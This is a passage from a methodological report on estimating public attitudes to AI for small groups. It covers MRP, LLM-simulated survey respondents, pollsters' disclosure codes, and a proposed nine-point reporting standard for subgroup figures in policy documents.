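Like weighting, MRP can't correct for differences between people who answer a survey and similar people who don't, and most validation studies can't detect such differences. Buttice and Highton drew their samples from the same large surveys they used to define true opinion, so any bias in who answered affected the estimates and the benchmark equally and cancelled out. Warshaw and Rodden's referendum test is stronger because the votes came from outside the surveys.

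*How Low Can You Go?* (2026) tested MRP on union membership. It found that state estimates were highly accurate and that county estimates closely matched direct survey figures in the few counties with enough interviews to compare. Those counties are the easiest to estimate, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy in counties with few interviews, where estimates depend mostly on the model. The paper also shows that estimates for congressional districts add up to the state figures, which is a useful check, though errors in different districts can cancel out in the total.

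One extension of MRP, described in the review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), first estimates the chance that people in each population cell end up in the sample, then adds that chance to the regression as a predictor. If the kinds of people who rarely join panels also worry more about AI, the model can capture that pattern. But the estimated chance is the same for everyone in a cell, so it can't correct for a difference between volunteers and non-volunteers of the same age, education and state.

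### Better models

The standard model pulls the estimate for every age band towards the overall average, ignoring the order of the bands. Analysts can instead use structured priors, which Yuxiang Gao, Lauren Kennedy and colleagues proposed in 2021, to pull each estimate towards those of neighbouring bands. For example, 45% of people nationally might expect harm from AI, compared with 55% in the first of three consecutive age bands and 51% in the third. If the middle band has almost no respondents, a structured prior pulls its estimate towards 53% instead of 45%.

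Structured priors work badly when opinion jumps between neighbouring bands. In Pew's June 2026 survey, for example, concern about AI jumped by 12 points between the two oldest age groups. With few interviews, a structured prior would shrink that jump.

Some versions of MRP replace the regression with machine learning. In 2019 James Bisbee used a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, which can find combinations of traits that the analyst didn't think to include, and reported more accurate estimates than standard MRP. In 2024 Max Goplerud found that multilevel regressions did about as well as machine learning once they included enough combinations of traits. Neither approach can make up for a missing predictor.

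Cross-validation helps an analyst choose between models. The analyst hides some of the data, fits each model to the rest and checks its predictions against the hidden part. To test estimates for places, the analyst has to hide whole places, so that the model can't learn from their residents. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) did this with local districts, using MRP to estimate how far people travel. Its 94% intervals contained the observed value for only 43% of population cells. In a separate check on five hidden districts, they contained every district average. Intervals for a small group within a place are therefore much less trustworthy than intervals for the place as a whole.

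Opinion polls are often too small for cross-validation to identify the better model. If states typically differ from the national figure by 3 points, a model that estimated every state's opinion exactly would have an average squared error of 0.2491, compared with 0.2500 for one that used the national figure for every state. In a poll of 1,500, the 0.0009 difference has a standard error of about 0.0008, so the better model would score clearly better in only about one poll in five.

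### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now fill small groups with answers from a large language model. They describe a person or group in a prompt and ask how that person would answer or what percentage of the group would choose each option. These simulated answers tend to exaggerate the differences between groups, whereas MRP tends to understate them.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four language models against two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They gave each model the demographic profile of a real respondent and asked for that person's answer. At best, the models were as accurate as a lookup table that returned the most common answer among people with the same profile. On the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

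The models exaggerated how strongly group membership predicts attitudes. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Simulated gaps between groups were two to four times as wide as the real ones, so a simulation could show the 6-point party gap on whether AI will harm society as 12 to 24 points. When Chen and colleagues asked which group was highest on an attitude, the models picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

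The best case for simulation comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, who tested newer models and asked for percentages instead of individual answers. They express a simulation's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. Their test covered 246 questions from five weekly *Economist*/YouGov polls, taken after the developers had trained the models, and 20 groups defined by traits such as age, party and 2024 vote. The last column converts their results into a typical error for a figure near 50%:

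| Estimate for a group | Worth in interviews with the group | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result, used for every group | 15 | 13 |
| Hierarchical model, no simulation | 16 | 13 |
| Machine-learning model, no simulation | 22 | 11 |
| Best language model, no real results | 27 | 10 |
| Same model, with its predicted gap added to the real overall result | 116 | 5 |
| Same model, shown the real overall result | 163 | 4 |

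Giving the model the overall result multiplies its value by six, because its errors for a group and for the whole population are similar. Suppose a model predicts 60% for a group and 50% for everyone, but the poll finds 40% overall. The model's prediction for the group was probably 10 points too high as well, so adding the predicted 10-point gap to the poll's 40% gives an estimate of 50% for the group. Bang and colleagues repeated the test on two later polls, and all eleven models again did better than the overall result alone.

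These results are hard to reconcile with gaps that are two to four times too wide. Doubling a gap produces as large an error as ignoring it, so a model that doubled gaps would be no more accurate than using the overall result for every group. The best model's predicted gaps must typically have been off by no more than about a third. The difference probably reflects both better models and a better question, since asking for a group's percentages doesn't prompt the model to act out a stereotype.

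The gain may be smaller for questions about AI. Groups in these polls differed from the overall result by about 13 points, because most questions were about politics and many groups were political. On such questions a model can predict a good deal from what people have already written. Where groups differ by only 5 points, as they often do on AI, the overall result is already about as accurate for a group as interviewing 100 of its members, so a simulation adds less. The comparison with hierarchical models is also uneven, because MRP needs individual answers, which YouGov doesn't publish.

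Bang and colleagues scored the simulations against the polls' published group figures, which come from YouGov's opt-in panel. A simulation that matches these figures to within 4 points also reproduces any bias in them, and opt-in samples are often least accurate for groups such as under-30s. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that published results may contain errors other than sampling error.

Average accuracy also hides large errors on some questions. On older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. The model was least accurate for populations with little presence online, where its estimates were only as accurate as 13 to 17 interviews. On one long-running American survey, they were as accurate as 345 interviews, which is suspiciously high, probably because the survey's results were in its training data.

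Bang and colleagues propose using simulation to get more from a survey budget, not to replace interviews. They advise measuring the overall result accurately instead of heavily oversampling groups, but keeping full samples for high-stakes questions and for populations that are underrepresented online. With 25 real interviews from a group, the best model's estimate was as accurate as one from 186 interviews, compared with at most 46 for methods without a language model. If this result held for questions about AI, it would be a large improvement for a poll with 30 effective interviews in a group.

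Running several language models doesn't reveal when one of them is wrong. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Together, the sixteen models that Bang and colleagues tested on the older surveys were worth 25 interviews, compared with 23 for the best one alone. The models probably learned from much the same public record, so they are likely to miss a recent local change in opinion until someone interviews people there.

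## Standards for reporting group results in AI policy

Governments and their advisers cite survey figures on particular groups' attitudes to AI when they decide where to spend money and how strictly to regulate. The figures usually come from someone else's survey, and citations often omit details such as the number of interviews. Pollsters' professional codes could prevent this, but they require much less information about a group than about a whole sample.

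### Group figures in policy documents

The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) describes a "clear regional–metro divide" in AI adoption, with 29% of organisations in regional areas adopting AI compared with 40% in metropolitan areas. It calls closing the gap critical for inclusive growth, but doesn't give the number of interviews behind either figure. The link beside the figures leads to a page about small and medium-sized businesses, so they may not cover all organisations, although the wording suggests they do.

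If the survey reached 300 metropolitan and 100 regional businesses, the 11-point gap would have a margin of error of ±10.5 points, so the true gap could be close to zero. With three times as many interviews, the margin would be ±6 points. The government also says that a higher proportion of regional businesses (26%) are unaware of AI opportunities, but it doesn't give the metropolitan figure.

Even a precise estimate of the 11-point gap would not explain it. Regional Australia has more farms, and if farms everywhere use less AI, the government should perhaps aim its help at farming rather than at regions. The raw gap shows where adoption is low, which may be all a minister needs to choose where to send advisers.

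In another Australian argument, *Government light touch regulation*, written for the Centre for Future Work, a think tank, Macdonald argues that hands-off regulation will not build the trust that Australia needs to benefit from AI. Macdonald starts from a comparison between countries, citing a survey in which an average of 42% of people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The survey covered 47 countries (Macdonald says 48) and was reported by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The Australian figure was 30% (Information Age, *Aussies more scared than excited about AI*, 2025).

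The study interviewed about 1,030 people per country on average, so the Australian figure has a margin of about ±3.4 points, assuming a design effect of 1.5 and that the volunteers answer as other Australians would. Chance can't explain a 12-point gap. The 42% average is less reliable, because it includes countries where an online sample reaches mostly urban, educated people. If the figures for 15 of the 47 countries were 15 points too high, the average would be nearly 5 points too high, and the real gap would be about 7 points.

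Macdonald's argument, though, depends only on the finding that few Australians think the benefits outweigh the risks, not on the comparison. That finding is consistent with Roy Morgan's, in which 65% said AI creates more problems than it solves. The Information Age headline overstates the 30% result, because people who don't think the benefits outweigh the risks may think the two balance. In the same study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of Australians expected a range of benefits from AI.

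Some official figures are more reliable. DSIT (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 30,698 people at randomly chosen addresses and found that 69% of adults in London had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 51% in North East England. If the number of interviews in each region was proportional to its population and the design effect was 1.5, that gap is 18 ± 4 points. London and the North East had the highest and lowest rates of any UK region, so the true gap is probably slightly smaller. Age may also explain part of it, since use falls steadily after 44 and London's population is young. DSIT draws 95% intervals on its bar charts, so a civil servant can check most comparisons by eye.

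*What the UK Thinks About AI*, a report by the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, claims that women are more likely than men to see AI as a risk. An ordinary poll can support this claim if the gap is as wide as the 7 points that Pew found in the United States, because the margin of error for a gap between men and women is about 5 points in a survey of 2,000 adults with a design effect of 1.4.

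The other claim is that people from ethnic minorities are more likely to say that cost stops them using generative AI. Suppose a survey of 2,000 adults asks this only of people who don't use it, about 41% of adults on DSIT's figures. If one adult in six belongs to an ethnic minority, about 137 minority respondents would answer, with an effective sample size near 100. Even for an answer that only 15% of people give, the gap would need to be about 8 points to be statistically significant. The label "ethnic minority" also combines people whose views may differ widely. In Pew's February survey, 30% of Asian Americans but only 15% of Black Americans expected AI to be positive for society, so a single figure for minorities would not have described either group.

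Many policy arguments don't need a group figure. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. At least 72% of any group that makes up half of the population must therefore agree, since the other half can account for at most 50 of the 86 points. For a group as small as the under-30s, who are a fifth of adults, the minimum is only 30%.

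### What the codes require

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), amended in June 2026, requires researchers to disclose some information when they publish and other information within 30 days of a request. When they publish, they must give the number of interviews in the whole sample, along with the sampling error if the sample is random. They have to supply the number of interviews in a subgroup only after a request. A pollster can therefore lead a press release with a figure for young adults without saying how many it interviewed, and still comply.

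For opt-in samples, AAPOR allows a measure of precision only if the researchers define it and describe in detail how they specified the underlying model, checked its assumptions and calculated the result. Researchers who don't do this must state that the sample is not random and that they give no measure of precision, and explain how this may affect the conclusions. The 2021 wording, in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, set the same condition but didn't require this statement. Reporting only "±3 points" for a poll of volunteers breaks both versions.

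AAPOR has never banned such figures outright. Nonbinding guidance from AAPOR (2016) lists four common methods for estimating the precision of opt-in samples:

- resampling, which recalculates the result on many random redraws from the sample;
- Bayesian credible intervals, which come from a statistical model;
- Taylor series linearization, an approximation for weighted estimates;
- the ordinary formula for a simple random sample.

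The European Survey Research Association is stricter than AAPOR. In *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media*, a statement for journalists, the ESRA Committee (2026) says that standard margins of error cannot be calculated for opt-in samples, and that any substitute depends on the assumptions of a model. It also advises against giving a single margin of "approximately 3%" for a whole survey, because the margin differs from one figure to the next. Like AAPOR, the committee accepts an interval from a model if the pollster explains the model. But it would keep results from weak polls off front pages, whereas AAPOR leaves that judgement to the reader.

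The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* gives members two working days, much less than AAPOR allows, to publish tables with the weighted and unweighted number of people in every demographic group, or to supply them on request. The council requires a statement about error only for polls of voting intention. The statement gives a party's true support a 9 in 10 chance of lying within 4 points of the estimate. That range is based on the record of national polls and doesn't hold for groups. Even a perfect random sample of 200 people would miss a true figure of 50% by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time.

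The British Polling Council's rules apply to governments that quote a member's poll. Its minutes for January 2022, published on the same page as the *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025), describe a minister who quoted one finding from a survey that a member had run for a government department. After someone asked for the other questions on the same subject, the council's president wrote to the department, which then released them.

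By 2025 members were less keen on this kind of disclosure. The council's officers wanted the duty to release related questions to cover all polls, but members objected, one because clients might commission less testing of campaign messages. Anthony Wells of YouGov warned of the opposite risk, that clients would end up "lying by omission". The meeting sent the proposal back for redrafting. It also agreed to set up a working party on MRP, after the president noted that the rules contained relatively little about it. The main rule for models currently covers elections and requires pollsters to give either each party's chance of winning a seat or its estimated share of the vote there.

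The *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014), from the international market research association ESOMAR and the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR), comes closest to a rule about small groups. It forbids claims about subgroups with "sample sizes too small for statistical reliability" but gives no minimum number, so firms with thresholds of 50 and 125 interviews can both say that they comply. It also asks for the main details of a poll to be online within 24 hours, but firms need to supply the number of interviews in each group only on request.

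| For a group figure | AAPOR (2026) | British Polling Council | ESOMAR and WAPOR (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interviews | Unweighted, within 30 days of a request | Weighted and unweighted, within 2 working days | Weighted and unweighted, on request |
| Effective sample size | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Smallest group to report | No rule | No rule | Must be large enough to be reliable, with no number |
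| Weak differences | General ban on overstating confidence | No rule | Avoid misleading comments on non-significant differences |
| "Don't know" answers | No specific rule | All answers, in the tables | Required if they affect the meaning |
| Number of comparisons made | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Statistical models | Enough detail to replicate them, within 30 days of a request | Estimates for each seat, in election models | Proprietary weighting methods may stay private |
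| Individual answers | On request, after up to a year | Tables only | Archiving encouraged |

### What pollsters publish about groups

Practice varies within organisations as well as between them. The methodology file for Pew's June 2026 survey gives the number of interviews and the margin of error by party, sex and chatbot use, but not for any age group or for the Asian adults whom Pew oversampled. Pew says sample sizes and margins for other groups are "available upon request". But it printed both for under-30s and Asian adults in its report on chatbots and health, which uses the same interviews. Readers of the article on young adults' growing concern about AI needed those numbers more than readers of the health report did.

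Under the British rules, a YouGov (2026) table of British voting intentions gives weighted and unweighted counts for the whole sample of 2,325 and for each of 19 groups, and labels the headline figures as the output of an MRP model. The 201 people aged 18 to 24 count as 244 after weighting, and the 641 people aged 65 and over count as 546. A reader who took 244 as the number of young people interviewed would calculate a margin of error of ±6.3 points, but the margin for 201 interviews would be ±6.9 even if they all had equal weight. However, like YouGov's American poll for CBS News, the table doesn't give enough information to calculate a group's effective sample size.

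| Survey | Published about groups | What to check before quoting a group |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Interviews and margins by age, ethnicity and other traits | Effective size, which the reader has to work out from the margin |
| Pew, June 2026 (methodology file) | Interviews and margins by party, sex and chatbot use | Age and ethnicity, in the health report or on request |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026 | Results for 32 countries, with about 1,000 or 500 interviews in each | Whom the online sample covers, such as affluent Indians |
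| YouGov, Britain, February 2026 | Weighted and unweighted counts for 19 groups | How unequal the weights are within each group |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Results by generation, with the years of birth | The generation's own size and margin, not those of all 1,397 adults |
| KPMG and Melbourne, 2025 | Results for 47 countries, with about 1,030 interviews each on average | How far the online volunteers resemble the country |

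### A standard for policy documents

A government department can refuse to cite a group figure supplied without the information needed to judge it, even though it can't change the pollsters' codes. The nine requirements below are for that purpose. Most are existing requirements from one of the codes, made more specific or applied earlier.

1. Print the number of interviews and the effective sample size for every group. The number of interviews alone can mislead, as it did for the 554 Asian adults in Pew's February survey, whose answers were worth about 306. The effective size should also allow for clustering, which happens when a survey interviews people who resemble each other. DSIT invited up to four adults per address and got 30,698 people from 19,552 households, or 1.57 each. The design effect from clustering is roughly 1 + (1.57 − 1) × r, where r is how alike the answers are within a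 household. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1.17, on top of the effect of weighting.

2. Give an interval for every difference that the text relies on. Most claims about groups are comparisons, and readers who have only the two separate margins tend to judge them wrongly. For an opt-in sample, the interval needs a sentence beside it saying that it assumes the volunteers, once weighted, answer like everyone else in their group. If the department isn't willing to defend that sentence, it should leave out the interval and say why.

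3. Choose a suppression rule before the fieldwork and print it with the results. Either Pew's rule or the health-statistics rule described earlier would do. The rule can have two levels, so that weak figures stay in the detailed tables but never reach a chart, a summary or a speech. Ofcom's *Data Guide* does this by deleting figures that rest on about ten people or fewer and putting those from fewer than 50 in italics, with a ban on reporting them.

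4. Name the population that the sample covers. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) describes New Zealanders as among the people most nervous about AI products "in the world", on the evidence of 31 markets. AAPOR requires researchers to describe the people that a sample leaves out, but only for random samples, although opt-in polls usually leave out more. Pollsters who use volunteers should also say how many respondents they removed from each group as bogus. AAPOR requires a description of such checks for the sample as a whole, and that can hide a problem confined to the under-30s.

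5. Say how many groups and questions the analysts examined, and which comparisons they had planned. A pollster that asks 20 questions and compares each of YouGov's 19 groups with everyone else makes 380 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about 19 of them would still come out as significant. None of the three codes requires this count. A dated page listing the main comparisons, written before the fieldwork, is enough to separate a planned test from a lucky find. Unplanned findings can still be worth publishing, as long as the text says that they were unplanned.

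6. Give the raw gap and the adjusted gap, and list the traits held constant. A department needs the raw gap to see how many people are affected, and the adjusted one to decide whom a programme should aim at. Pew's footnote on Asian Americans lists the traits but leaves out the size of the remaining gap.

7. Show the share of each group that was not sure or gave no answer. ESOMAR and WAPOR point out that a finding can mean something quite different if 50% of people don't know instead of 5%. They require the figure when it is likely to matter, which leaves the decision to the people who want to publish the finding. Printing it every time takes one column.

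8. For a modelled figure, publish the predictors, the population table and the results of a test against known answers. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of a group's estimate comes from its own answers and how much from the model's assumptions, or how large the errors are likely to be. If a language model supplied any of the answers, AAPOR now requires the report to say so, and it no longer allows the words "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI.

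9. Release the individual answers and the weights, with names and other identifying details removed. AAPOR lets researchers hold data back for up to a year, by which time a government may have finished its consultation and passed its law. Data cited in a policy document should be available on the day that the document appears. Small groups are the hardest case, because someone who knows a respondent's age, ethnicity and district may be able to pick that person out, and AAPOR now tells researchers to consider what AI tools can do with released data. Dropping the district and using broad age bands removes much of the risk. Data about First Nations people in Australia need a further exception, since the Australian Government has committed itself to the principle that their communities control how others collect, share and use such data.

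### A rewritten headline

The Next Web's headline about Pew's June 2026 survey was "Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI". Rewritten to this standard, it would be:

*Concern about AI rises among Americans under 30, from 47% to 55% in a year*

The new version is three words longer. It leaves out "most" because the survey only just supports a majority, and "now" because the share may already have passed half the year before. The rise has better support than either word. Below the article, or behind a link, would come the details:

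| | Adults aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|
| Population covered | People in the United States, outside institutions, who speak English or Spanish |
| Interviews | 761 in 2025 and 569 in 2026 |
| Effective sample size | About 545 and 435 |
| More concerned than excited | 47% ± 4.2, then 55% ± 4.7 |
| Change over the year | +8 points, between 2 and 14 |
| Other answers in 2026 | 11% more excited; about a third equally both, or no answer |
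| Other age groups in 2026 | 51% at 30–49, 47% at 50–64, 59% at 65 and over |
| Groups examined | Four age groups in six yearly surveys, or 60 possible comparisons over time |
| Planned comparisons | For Pew to supply |
| Gap adjusted for education and income | For Pew to supply |

Under the standard, the article could not say that over-65s are still the most worried, because the 4-point gap between them and the under-30s has a margin of error of about 6 points. It could say that under-30s are more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, because that gap is larger than its margin of error.

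The British Polling Council asks members to check, where practical, the figures that a client first publishes from their polls. But in this case Pew was its own client, and nobody was responsible for checking The Next Web's later report. ESOMAR and WAPOR say that a research organisation normally can't answer for reports by others, though it should be ready to correct them. The surest protection is for the pollster to write a sound headline, since many outlets copy it.

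### Cost and readability

Most of the standard takes little work to meet. The software that weights a survey can also report each group's effective sample size and the confidence interval for any difference. British polling firms already publish unweighted counts for every group within two working days. Reporting adjusted gaps requires a regression for each claim in the text, which is perhaps an afternoon's work for an analyst. Testing a model and preparing data for release take more work.

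If a department finds that the figure it wanted to use is too weak, the large cost is for more interviews. Estimating a group's views to within ±5 points takes about 540 interviews at a design effect of 1.4. A proportional sample would need 10,800 people to include that many from a group that makes up 5% of adults. Adding an oversample to an ordinary survey of 1,000 would take only about 490 extra interviews. This is a lot for a news story but not for a spending decision. The Australian Government has put $17 million into a programme that helps small businesses adopt AI, and a survey large enough to show which businesses need the help would probably cost a tiny fraction of that.

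Polling firms might also lose clients who want to publish only the convenient results, as some British Polling Council members feared. A standard that binds only the firms would push those clients towards firms outside the council. A standard that binds the departments and advisers who cite polls would give clients a reason to ask for full disclosure, because a figure without it would be useless for lobbying. AAPOR also requires clients who publish results to disclose the methods.

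The objection about readability is fair for speeches, where nobody can read out intervals. A minister can say that concern about AI has risen among young people and leave the numbers to the published document, which can give the rise as "between 2 and 14 points". The ESRA committee recommends drawing the interval on every chart with a short explanation, and expects audiences to get used to it quickly. This is only a prediction, but DSIT already publishes charts of this kind for general readers.

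Newspapers can also report survey details in a data box. ESOMAR and WAPOR publish short examples that list the firm, the sponsor, the number of interviews, the dates and the method, but these describe only the whole sample. One more line, such as "Under-30s: 569 interviews, ±4.7 points", would give the number of interviews and margin of error for the group in the headline.

### Suppression and invisible minorities

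The most serious objection to suppression rules is that they remove from published results the people governments know least about. The Australian plan names First Nations people, women, people with disability and remote communities as groups that need particular consideration. If First Nations people are about 3% of adults, a survey of 1,000 would include around 30 of them, and every rule based on effective interviews would withhold their results. The published table would then have rows for men and women but perhaps none for First Nations people, and a minister might conclude that they have no particular view of AI.

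Part of good reporting is to keep a table row for a group even when the survey interviewed too few of its members to give a result. From a row such as "First Nations people: 30 interviews, too few to report", readers can see that the survey can't answer the question for that group. If the row is missing, they have no sign that the question should have been asked. Publishing a figure of 60% from those 30 interviews would be worse than leaving the row out, because the true share could be anywhere between about 40% and 77%, even if all the interviews were weighted equally. A government that based a programme on that figure might harm the group it meant to help.

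The better remedy is to interview more members of the group. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, used four separate studies that the polling firm Opinium ran in April 2026, covering the general public, young people, university students and employers. The student study had 1,000 respondents, weighted to match British students on traits such as gender and age. Students are roughly one adult in twenty, so an ordinary sample of 2,000 would have included about 100. With equal weights and random selection, the margin of error is ±10 points for 100 students and ±3 for 1,000. But among online volunteers, oversampling can also bring in more people who falsely claim to belong to the group, as in YouGov's survey of British churchgoing, so it works best with a randomly recruited panel.

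If a department can't pay for that, it can combine surveys. Five quarterly polls of 1,000 adults would include about 150 First Nations respondents, with an effective sample size near 107 and a margin of error of ±9.5 points. That is precise enough to publish if the interval is shown. Combining surveys only works if every poll asks the same question and opinion stays fairly steady between polls.

A model is the cheapest option, but it can also hide a minority's views. With 30 effective interviews and groups that typically differ from the country by 5 points, partial pooling gives the group's own answers a weight of 23%. A group 15 points more worried than the country would, on average, appear only 3 or 4 points more worried. Its figure in the table would look precise and almost identical to the national one. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should print the weight given to the group's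 own answers, so that readers can see that most of the estimate comes from other people's answers.

Some groups can't be reached by any of the three methods. The ESRA committee accepts opt-in surveys of groups that random samples can hardly reach, such as refugees and homeless people, if the report says that the results usually can't be generalised to the whole group. Governments can also consult these groups directly. Consultation doesn't produce percentages, but it can show what people are worried about and why, which a national poll with 30 respondents from the group can't. The Australian Government has promised to carry out the relevant parts of its plan in partnership with First Nations communities. That partnership would be a better source on their concerns about AI than a crosstab.

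A department has to choose between these methods early, because an oversample must be in the contract before the first interview. It can still merge old polls or fit a model after the results arrive.
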